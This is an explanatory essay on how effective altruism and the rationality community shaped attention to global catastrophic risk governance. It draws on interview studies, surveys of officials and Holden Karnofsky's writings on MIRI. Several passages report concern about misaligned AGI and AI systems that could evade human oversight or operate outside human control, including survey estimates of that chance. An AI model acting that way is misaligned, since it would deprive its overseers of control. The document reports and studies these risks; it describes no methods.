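# Effective altruism and the people who keep attention on global catastrophic risk governance

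## Catastrophic-risk governance, effective altruism and the rationality community

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of serious harm to humanity worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Governments tend to act on such risks after a disaster and then lose interest. Between disasters, a fairly small set of officials, researchers, lawyers and funders has kept attention on them, and many of these people have ties to two overlapping movements. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The rationality community formed around the internet forum LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. Its members care about better reasoning and were early to worry about AI. People disagree about how far these movements decided who works on catastrophic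 risk and which risks come first, and in 2026 the question became a political fight in the United States.

### Terms

An existential risk is the most severe kind of GCR, one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. Many global catastrophes would cause neither. *Global catastrophic risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives the example of a natural pandemic that kills hundreds of millions. It also cites the Black Death, which killed about a tenth of the world's population with no obvious effect on humanity's long-term prospects.

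Usage of "global catastrophic risk" (GCR) is looser than the definitions, so two people who say they work on it may mean rather different things. Seth Baum, who directs a small think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, explained in a 2013 interview that some people count events like the Second World War, while many others use "GCR" almost as a synonym for existential risk. His interviewers worked for the funder now called Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest source of money for AI safety work. The funder's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) uses the term in a sense close to the narrow one, for risks bad enough to change humanity's course over the very long term.

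GCR governance is a deliberately broad term for the laws, institutions, norms and private arrangements meant to reduce these risks. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed people in companies and civil society as well as civil servants, reasoning that public and private actors together govern emerging technology. Examples of GCR governance include the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 for nuclear weapons, a synthetic DNA company checking its customers' orders for dangerous sequences, and the European Union's AI Act, which obliges makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI danger that both movements stress most is misaligned AGI, an AI at least as capable as humans across most tasks that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

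### Why attention lapses

Richard Posner, a judge on a US federal appeals court, gave an early systematic account in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He restated it in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. If a wave of that size comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, its expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) is a loss of 2,500 lives a year. Sirens, broadcasts and lessons for people on the coast would have cost far less than a loss of that size would justify spending. But a politician with a four-year term has to pay for the sirens now, with only about a 4 percent chance that the wave comes before the term ends. Officials also face more risks than they can attend to, so they ignore those below some threshold. Small countries wait for large ones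 to pay, and large ones hold back so as not to reward the waiting. A similar problem exists between generations, since people not yet born have the most to gain from preventing extinction but cannot vote for it.

Living voters do little to correct this. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) quotes the former trader Nassim Taleb's observation that anyone can add up what a precaution costs, but hardly anyone can tell whether it prevented a disaster or nothing would have happened anyway. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) argues that politicians who ignore an exotic risk are very unlikely to face scrutiny for it later. These are arguments about incentives rather than measurements of how people vote, but they fit cases that ignorance cannot explain. Before New Orleans flooded in 2005, the US Army Corps of Engineers had put the annual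 probability of such a flood at 0.33 percent, which comes to almost 10 percent over thirty years, as Posner (2008) noted in *Public policy towards catastrophe*.

Administrative routine makes matters worse. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs weighs the costs and benefits of the rules that US federal agencies send it, but has very little say over what they choose to work on. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) therefore describes the process as almost entirely reactive.

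Posner also tried to quantify the neglect by running a cost-benefit calculation backwards. He divided yearly spending on a risk by the loss the event would cause, which gives the annual probability at which that spending would be about right. At $2 million a life, a two-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people would cause a loss of $3 quadrillion. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on the problem, which made sense only if such an asteroid struck about once in 800 million years. The estimated rate was once in 250,000 years. In *The Big One*, a long and often exasperated review of the book, Parson (2007) objected that the method compares totals and ignores what an extra dollar would achieve; if no measure can lower a risk, nothing should be spent on lowering it, however terrible the outcome. He still accepted the conclusion about asteroids. Effective altruists call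 what Posner was measuring neglectedness, meaning how little money and labour a problem receives relative to its size.

Yudkowsky's chapter is about the errors people make in thinking about events they have never seen. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, and they have no memory of human extinction to recall. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they have known as the worst possible. Concern also does not grow with the size of the harm. In one experiment, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Extinction seems to put some people in a different frame of mind. Yudkowsky describes people who would never hurt a child but who respond to the idea of extinction with "maybe the human species doesn't really deserve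 to survive".

After a disaster, people make the opposite error and overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists asked two groups whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge that might cause a flood. In the group told only what the city had known, 76 percent thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions, but 57 percent of the group also told that the flood had occurred found the city negligent. Yudkowsky argues that this hindsight bias leads people to draw overly specific lessons. His example is that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US aviation authority banned box-cutters from aircraft, but few people drew the broader lesson that they should prepare for things they do not expect. Most of these experiments concern small, ordinary stakes, and it is Yudkowsky's own inference that their findings apply to the end of the world.

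In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Jonathan Wiener (2016), a law professor at Duke University, gave psychological and political reasons why societies mismanage very rare catastrophes. He contrasted this problem with the familiar "tragedy of the commons", in which users ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains from taking more. Societies can learn to solve that problem because they can see the resource running down, but they get no practice with very rare catastrophes. Wiener named three causes of the mismanagement. People can't call an example to mind, they grow numb as the number of deaths rises, and the usual deterrents fail because courts and voters can hardly punish anyone after a catastrophe that has destroyed them too. He considered the inability to learn from experience the best reason to act in advance, more so than uncertainty about the odds.

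In his 2005 review of Posner's book, Wiener cited research by Paul Slovic and others in which people overestimated rare risks that they dreaded, rather than ignoring them. Parson reads the evidence as a threshold effect, in which people ignore a small probability until something about the risk, such as its being unknown or uncontrollable, catches their attention, and then tend to overestimate it. That would produce bursts of alarm separated by long periods of inattention. Wiener added that experts are the ones who stay worried between those bursts. The public is often more anxious than experts about familiar dangers, but experts are more anxious about the "uncommons". If he is right, the subject will depend on small groups of specialists, whatever their philosophical beliefs.

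### How three groups came together

One group came from charitable giving. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left a hedge fund and in 2007 founded GiveWell, which researches how much good charities do per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Both organizations initially focused on global poverty and health, not human extinction.

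The rationality community started from nearly the opposite position. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, initially to speed up the arrival of AGI. According to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the staff turned to the dangers in 2005 because they had concluded that a superintelligence might kill everyone. The organisation is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). LessWrong grew up around a set of Yudkowsky's essays known as "The Sequences", and its users valued quantitative reasoning and a willingness to accept inconvenient conclusions.

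Academic philosophers made up the third group. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study existential risk, and directed it until the university closed it in 2024. He drew on a moral argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought most people see the larger gap between the first two outcomes, but he saw it between the last two, because only the last would also prevent all future human history. He seems to have been right about most people. Nathan and Hyams cite a survey study by Schubert and colleagues in which the public did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. Philosophers in the movement later used the name longtermism for the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Many effective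 altruists do not hold this view and give to malaria nets or animal welfare.

The three groups already shared people and publications when a group of Oxford academics coined the term "effective altruism" in 2011. Yudkowsky wrote his chapter for a volume that Bostrom was editing with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and the August 2006 draft bears the Singularity Institute's address. In 2008, the year the volume appeared, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, to show a flaw in how scientists estimate tiny risks in *Probing the Improbable*. If a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the reader learns little about the true chance. A year later Ord was asking people to pledge their income to fight poverty. Open Philanthropy began as a project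 inside GiveWell.

A 2014 survey of the field found seven organisations working on global catastrophic risk in general. The two largest, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, had budgets of about $1.1 million each. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had made about $330 million in grants on AI risk alone by 2023.

### Others who were already worried

Others were working on the subject before these groups. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and it has published its Doomsday Clock since 1947. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent complained that people generally underestimate how much would be lost if humanity went extinct. The astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Hour* in 2003, and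 Posner's book came out seven years before effective altruism had its name. Funding also came from outside these groups. The Skoll Global Threats Fund made grants of roughly $10 million in 2011, mostly on climate change, when the Future of Humanity Institute was operating on about a tenth of that.

These people and the newer groups took part in each other's work. Posner wrote a chapter for Bostrom's volume, and Wiener presented his argument in a public lecture, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Baum's institute is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy listed it alongside MIRI in 2014 and Baum posts on the EA Forum, but he and his colleagues set it up as an independent body concerned with all kinds of catastrophic risk.

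### Four kinds of influence

Effective altruists and rationalists could have shaped GCR governance by recruiting people into the field, paying them, supplying their arguments, or setting the order in which they take up the risks, and each kind of influence leaves different evidence.

Field-building, which funders also call capacity-building, uses courses, fellowships, events and career advice to bring people and institutions into a field. Researchers can ask people what brought them in, but someone who credits a fellowship might have found the work without it. The important measure is counterfactual influence, the difference something made compared with what would have happened in its absence.

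Grants are easier to trace, but they raise the same difficulty. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher whose line of work ten other teams are also pursuing, so a grant to her may change very little. They also describe a long dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the money helped the company speed up AI progress and so raised the danger. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety.

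The spread of the movements' arguments is harder to trace than their money. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of people who share beliefs, standards of evidence and policy aims, and whose expertise shapes policy. The movements look much like one. But an official who worries about engineered viruses could have got that concern from an EA research fellow, from Posner, or from a virologist unfamiliar with both.

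In 2004 Posner singled out four risks, which give a baseline for comparing later priorities: asteroids, a particle-accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's review, he set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance before they became a real threat. Yudkowsky was already working on that threat when the review appeared, and it later became the movement's top priority. That change does not show whether governments and other funders reordered their own priorities because of the movement or because AI improved.

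A person's connection to EA does not settle any of this, because membership, funding and agreement do not always go together. The movement keeps no general register of members, and someone who has signed the Giving What We Can pledge may care only about malaria. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Campos and Schiff count him among the new donors with weaker ties to the original circle. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 over fears much like those Yudkowsky had been voicing for almost two decades, but that is not evidence that he had joined the movement or taken its funding. OpenAI took $30 million from Open Philanthropy, yet part of the community around that funder now considers the company one of those most responsible for making AI more dangerous.

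## What policymakers and scientists said about catastrophic risk

Nathan and Hyams, two researchers at the University of Warwick, interviewed policymakers who govern new technologies and scientists who develop them about catastrophic risk. They published their study of policymakers in 2021 and their study of scientists, *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, in 2022. They were looking for obstacles to good governance, not evidence of effective altruism's influence, but judging what the movement changed requires some idea of what officials and scientists already believed. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

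### Sixteen policymakers

The 16 interviews with policymakers took place from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. Some interviewees were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. All of them dealt with AI or biotechnology, but not all worked on catastrophes. The researchers chose people for what they were likely to know (purposive sampling) and looked for a mix of seniority, employer and technology. They started with trusted contacts and organisations they approached directly, then found more people through those (snowball sampling). This got them some very senior interviewees, but it also tied the sample to their own circle.

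They asked about dangers over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance dealt with them, and what stood in the way. They analysed the answers using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of the transcripts with codes, then keep revising and grouping the codes until broader themes emerge. For instance, "disaster as motivator" became part of "reactiveness", which became part of a theme of scepticism. The method can show which attitudes exist and how they relate to each other, but not how many people hold each one.

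Interviewees were widely sceptical of existing governance, whatever technology or institution they worked on. In early 2020 a UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An AI policy author, pressed on what would happen if an AI quickly acquired powerful and perhaps malign abilities, replied, "I'm not sure…what the response would be". Several interviewees thought better systems would come only after something had gone badly wrong. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 spread around the world, a senior epidemiologist who had advised governments recalled that the United States had rethought its approach to threats only after September 11, and feared the same for pandemics: "Something's going to happen, and then it's going to be obvious".

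Interviewees mostly described incentives when they discussed causes, which Nathan and Hyams cover under the theme of realism. The epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because emergencies are treated as unpredictable, one-off events. An intergovernmental civil servant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to member states' mandates, the news cycle and rivalry with other agencies, none of which gives them a reason to look for risks. The health security lead expected the government of any country that produces something vital to serve its own citizens first, whatever agreements it has signed.

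Yet they doubted that power politics explained everything. A former government researcher who had moved to civil society thought legislators were simply overloaded, like "single parents with three jobs". Others distrusted grand designs, which Nathan and Hyams call a "Burkean mood", after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. The health security lead said, "No matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work", and blamed turf battles and mission creep.

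Here Nathan and Hyams come closest to comparing people who focus on GCR with their colleagues. As a rough generalisation, people who handled specific problems day to day said less about power politics and were more likely to distrust grand designs and look for the next thing they could achieve. For example, after answering a question about future threats, a UK research policy official went straight on to practical lessons from Covid-19, such as avoiding red tape. People whose jobs did not centre on GCR also seemed less hopeful that anyone could govern it well. With only 16 people split into two groups, these differences are at most suggestive.

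Interviewees were more hopeful about the influence one person could have, especially when an issue was new. One with long UN experience said that people can rarely make a difference once "political positions have already crystallised", whereas someone who helps define the terms of a new subject can steer the later discussion. The same person thought that a short conversation with a future adviser to a sovereign wealth fund might turn out to be the most important thing they ever did, but added that "I'll never know", which shows how hard it is for people to judge their own counterfactual influence.

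One interviewee who works to influence legislators said he had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that some aspects of GCR deserved more attention. He then helped the aide make a small change to the wording of a directive so that a significant sum would go to ethics research on the subject. The member, he said, "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues". This is his own account, and someone else might have asked for the same wording. But it shows that a change can need very little political support when hardly anyone else is paying attention.

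Much of the remaining optimism was about governance outside government. A biotechnology policy expert wanted new forums to connect scientists with regulators, just below the level of formal decisions. The head of a non-governmental organisation (NGO) wanted to reward scientists for working on policy, because that work currently brings them neither profit nor tenure. Others pointed to codes of conduct, or to the banks, insurers and pension funds that decide where money goes. But another NGO director warned that businesses facing safeguards in one place may move somewhere without them. Interviewees did not naturally bring up new public bodies, such as a commissioner for future generations, and Nathan and Hyams suggested further study of how far policymakers avoid proposing reforms to their own institutions.

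### Three levels of obstacle

Nathan and Hyams sorted these answers into micro-, meso- and macro-level factors, using a scheme from Rickards and colleagues' study of climate policy.

| Level | What it covers | Obstacles | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Individuals and their dealings with each other | No new ones | Individual action; help for non-governmental organisations |
| Meso | Organisations and institutions | Short-term incentives; unhelpful policy language; inertia; a topic that slips off the agenda | Better policy language; momentum once a reform has begun; institutional reform, which interviewees seldom raised |
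| Macro | Society, culture and the economy | Economic and strategic competition | None |

The lack of opportunities at the macro level is partly a matter of definition, since any change has to start with some person or institution. Some failures happen almost by accident, when overstretched people let the subject drop even though nobody opposes preparing for a catastrophe. Better routines and persistent individuals can correct that. Failures that come from military rivalry, economic competition or the pressure of elections are much harder to correct, because powerful people gain from the present arrangements. Nathan and Hyams think that changing those arrangements probably requires support from voters or political leaders. If they are right, a small network of researchers, advisers and funders can do a good deal to reduce neglect but little to reduce rivalry between states.

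### The "GCR brand"

One code in the analysis, "GCR brand", covers what happens when somebody uses the term in front of officials, and is based on two interviewees. One said that talk of GCR "scares" senior leaders, that people working on risk mitigation would find it "too far out", and that "tail end risk mitigation" might fit better with ideas they already use. The other, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that in three to five years it would be possible to tell a four-star general about working on existential risk and "not be looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper".

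The interviewee who advised against the term had also raised the dangers of AGI with decision-makers, influenced by theoretical work on the subject. So at least one person was bringing the argument to government without using its vocabulary. A search of official documents for "existential risk" would miss this part of the movement's influence. Nathan and Hyams concluded that familiar risk language is more likely to persuade policymakers, although talking about global catastrophic risk may help make the public aware of the whole category.

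In 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), began asking British parliamentarians to support a statement that mentions "the risk of extinction from AI". In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings that she gave for the group between September 2024 and February 2026, nearly all of them to parliamentarians in person. More than 100 parliamentarians signed the statement, although staffers and MPs who saw the draft had warned her that nobody would sign one that mentioned extinction. She reports that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues.

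This is a campaigner's account of her own campaign, and signing a statement is a smaller commitment for an elected politician than spending a budget is for an official. The statement could also cite Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies, who had by then warned of extinction themselves. A civil servant in 2019 could not point to such warnings. García Martínez gives part of the credit to visible harms such as deepfakes and to the speed of AI development. Still, the warning that the word would put everyone off was wrong for this group.

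The campaign's language has reached the parliamentary record. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a peer called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and thanked ControlAI for help with the speech. The same peer quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. However, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills of this type very rarely become law.

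Ministers have been more guarded. The minister Kanishka Narayan answered a question put to the technology department in February 2026 about how the government coordinates its preparations for a loss of control over AI. He said that "many experts" take the possibility seriously and pointed to research at the AI Security Institute, a government body (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He attributed the worry to experts without fully endorsing it, but six years earlier the AI policy writer whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed could not say what the response to such a crisis would be.

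### Fifteen researchers

For their 2022 study, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 15 researchers and technologists, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. Four-fifths worked in the United States and the rest in the European Union. More than a third were at the top of their field. Nathan and Hyams again found interviewees through contacts and snowball sampling, but they also sought people to fill gaps in seniority, gender, geography and familiarity with policy. The journal received the paper in January 2021, so the interviews took place at least 22 months before ChatGPT was released.

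The strongest theme was what Nathan and Hyams call the "engineering mindset", in which curiosity about how things work crowds out interest in governing them. One AI researcher felt happier "just focusing on understanding and building stuff". A senior researcher in the same field found policy a mixture of "boring and distressing". An experienced epidemiologist recognised that governance mattered but said, "I'm not a big mover in that circle." None of them denied that the risks were worth somebody's time, but they treated an interest in governance as a personal taste that a scientist could reasonably lack.

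A computer scientist said in an interview that AGI developers know someone will have to build the institutions and laws to control what they are making, but think of it as "somebody else's job". A biologist said that some colleagues "don't want to be governed". Another researcher thought that most people who work on making AI more capable would oppose any governance of their research, and that scientists had "a lot of growing up" to do.

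Several interviewees saw governance as their own concern. One biologist had helped set up a consortium of gene-synthesis companies that screen their orders, and had to "stare down" people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it. A microbiologist had moved into policy work. Others talked in detail about limits on publishing dangerous findings, encrypted screening of DNA orders and legal personhood for advanced AI. These interviewees tended to present themselves as exceptions in an indifferent profession, a pattern that Nathan and Hyams call exceptionalism.

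So many exceptions may mean that scientists care more about policy than they admit to each other, or that the study attracted the ones who care. Nathan and Hyams don't choose between these explanations. *Unmet Expectations*, a later survey of 127 life scientists at one US university, gives some support to the idea that concern is more common than scientists suppose. Most respondents rated their own laboratories as having low or no potential for harm, yet almost all thought that life scientists could do more to reduce risks from accidents, misuse and the release of dangerous information. The average answer was "a moderate amount". This suggests that respondents were concerned, but they may have thought that other laboratories should do the extra work.

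Interest also tended to come from people in neighbouring fields, who had little control over the technology that worried them. A researcher who had seen norms develop around DNA synthesis was "amazed" that the neighbouring field of protein design had none. Nathan and Hyams relate this to David Collingridge's 1980 argument that, by the time people understand a technology's effects, it may be too entrenched to change. Scientists at the early stages therefore have more power than they realise, but in these interviews those with direct control over a technology often ignored that power.

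AI and biology researchers described self-governance in similar ways. One said it was "the only thing that seems to be happening" in AI. The biologist who helped found the consortium said the problem was not a desire to self-govern, "it's that we can't get anyone else to govern us". Another interviewee thought self-governance was the only option because nobody outside the field understands the issues well enough. An AI expert warned of putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". Several people admired the consortium's system, but it is largely voluntary and covers only about 80 percent of orders. Almost nobody mentioned giving a say to the wider public, whom a catastrophe would affect.

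Interviewees usually started with money when they explained why scientists behave as they do. They said that technical work pays best, so people in Washington who understand both technology and policy leave for California, and that academics follow funding rules because breaking them means losing the grant. The biologist from the consortium preferred to find arrangements that already suited everyone's interests rather than try to change anyone's mind. When pressed on how he had come to care himself, he laughed and said that he understood other people's minds better than his own. Interviewees also mentioned academic fashion. One said that predicting a DNA sequence's function from the sequence alone would greatly help screening, but that funders prefer "sexier" research.

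In the two studies, policymakers and scientists each expected a good deal from the other. Policymakers placed many of their hopes in scientists, companies and funders. Many scientists regarded governance as a job for others, and the remedies they proposed were often regulation of the technology companies or incentives set from outside. This leaves plenty of room for a small number of people who choose to do the work that falls between them.

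### Effective altruism and misaligned AI in the interviews

In the main text of the 2021 study, Nathan and Hyams never mention effective altruism or the rationality community. The movements are represented in the literature they cite, which includes Bostrom, Ord and Yudkowsky as well as Posner and Wiener. But they do not report any policymaker citing either movement as a reason for caring about catastrophe. The closest case is the interviewee who raised AGI with decision-makers, drawing on theoretical work in this literature.

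Nathan and Hyams write that "a small minority" of the scientists did allude to effective altruism, and they quote two. The first is the AI researcher who was happier building things and who also supplied the line about somebody else's job. They said that effective altruists and people close to the rationality community are often the ones who "manage to really stick with this topic", meaning governance, because they try to be very organised about their priorities, goals and values. The second works to reform academic institutions out of concern about dangerous technology. They do not identify as an effective altruist, but said that virtually any effective altruist would consider them "aligned with their causes and interest".

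Nathan and Hyams conclude from this that the movement is an independent force in research culture, though not a mainstream one, and offer it as an example of a framework that motivates some scientists to think about governance. They then recommend "promoting or better understanding" what makes it attractive, but two people are little evidence for that recommendation. One was describing other people's persistence, and the other rejected the label. Neither said, in the passages quoted, that the movement had brought them to the subject. An organised person who was already worried about catastrophe might well find effective altruism appealing, in which case the persistence came before the interest in the movement.

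The observation about persistence is still interesting because it explains why some people keep working on catastrophic risk, which funding alone would not. Nathan and Hyams write that the subject tends to be "either easily dismissed, or the domain of a band of obsessives". They attribute this to people misjudging unlikely disasters, combined with an engineering mindset that makes it respectable to ignore them. Scientists can return to their laboratory work without having to justify it, but someone who has deliberately ranked the world's problems and put this one near the top has a reason to carry on when colleagues lose interest. However, Nathan and Hyams had no measure of what such people would have done without effective altruism, and surveys of career influences come only somewhat closer to providing one.

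They add in a footnote that effective altruism had recently tended to see misaligned AGI as "a real, if low probability, danger". Few of the AI researchers' colleagues seem to have shared this view. The senior researcher who found policy boring called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work "very interesting", but said that most of the people doing it were not AI researchers and that only a "small minority" took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously. Several interviewees described AI safety as a community separate from AI research, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a prominent exception. One interviewee who worked on artificial life was directly concerned with avoiding misaligned AI.

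That separation still existed in 2025. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. The paper attributes this to a gap in knowledge, and its opening compares sceptics of AI safety to sceptics of climate science. But the same correlation would appear if people who were already worried were more likely to read the safety literature.

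### Officials after ChatGPT

Later surveys reached more people than the interviews did, and one used random sampling. In *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose significantly, most among Republicans, a majority of whom came to support it. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out causes other than ChatGPT's release, but the timing fits the view, common among the 2020 interviewees, that policymakers respond to events. The officials worried mostly about surveillance, misinformation, political polarisation and threats to democracy. They felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and did not expect to make any soon.

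*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts, 87 percent of whom had served or were serving in the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. About a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent. Many respondents evidently think AI could escape human control without killing millions of people.

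Some public summaries overstate these results. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but their median estimate was 33 percent. According to the report's foreword, a majority of respondents rate the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That majority is 61 percent of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

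The sample has the same weakness as the Warwick interviews, because the think tank found respondents through professional networks and their suggestions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it may contain too many people who already consider AI important, and 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey is the best recent evidence of what security officials think about AI risk, but one of its supporting partners, the Future of Life Institute, has a strong view on the subject and wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The think tank's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute helped to design the survey.

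The obstacles had changed less than the level of concern. Fifty-nine percent of respondents named speed of response as one of the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 48 percent named legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent named coordination between government and business. Several said no framework exists for acting on a warning sign. One wrote of the national security community, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Others said the government lacks the expertise to check what AI companies tell it. This problem came up less in 2020, when interviewees complained more that officials defer to technical experts in general.

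Security officials now seem more worried about biological risks from AI than many specialists are. Mauro reports that 70 percent of those asked thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of biological weapons development. This surprised Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* often doubted that AI could design a worse pathogen than nature does, or that an attacker would need it. Whether Wiener is right that experts are the ones who stay worried about rare catastrophes therefore depends on which experts he means.

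A vocal minority of the security officials rejected AGI and superintelligence as ways of thinking about policy. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy." Another suspected that companies would keep changing the definitions to attract investment.

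## How the movement came to take misaligned AGI seriously

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, went on to direct most of the money for work on misaligned AGI, but he started out as a sceptic. In 2012 he explained at length why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. Four years later he made AI risk his foundation's biggest bet of the year. He published his reasons at each stage, often with probabilities, so readers can see which arguments changed his mind and how much the movement influenced him.

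### The case against the Singularity Institute

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalled that he first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people in the circle around Yudkowsky's writings. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that it might not share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the details, and he took the lack of expert support as a sign that strong counterarguments existed. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

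Supporters kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and in 2012 Karnofsky answered in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. As he understood it, the institute wanted to work out how to give an AGI goals in harmony with human values before anyone built one. Yudkowsky called such a machine "Friendly". Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute succeeded in designing this machine and switched it on, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its argument that the design was safe. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and that by the institute's own reasoning even a small error would be fatal. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove a system secure and later discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure".

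Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AGI. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. He called software like this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which works out the best action and then carries it out. Nearly all the software he knew could run as a tool, so he expected that an AGI could too, and that people could then use it to study the safety problem. If he was right, the institute was adding to the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

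The institute's scenario also required a sudden jump to AGI from a world much like that of 2012. If narrower AI systems transformed the world first, a theory written beforehand would probably be useless. Karnofsky compared some of the work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. He saw a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

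Neither of his two figures is an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. He was gloomier than the institute about the danger of launching an all-powerful agent. He added that the more common doubts, about how soon AGI would come or how powerful it would be, would not have put him off by themselves.

In the rest of the post, Karnofsky wrote that the organisation had few impressive endorsements and that its staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational without much to show for it. He also noted that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. Karnofsky still considered reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. He suggested that donors who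 cared about it put money aside in a dedicated fund rather than give to a group just because they knew of no other.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky announced the reversal that September in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). According to the longer account, his main mistake had been to assume that any important topic has a community of qualified people who understand it, and that their silence meant they had good reasons to disagree with MIRI. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

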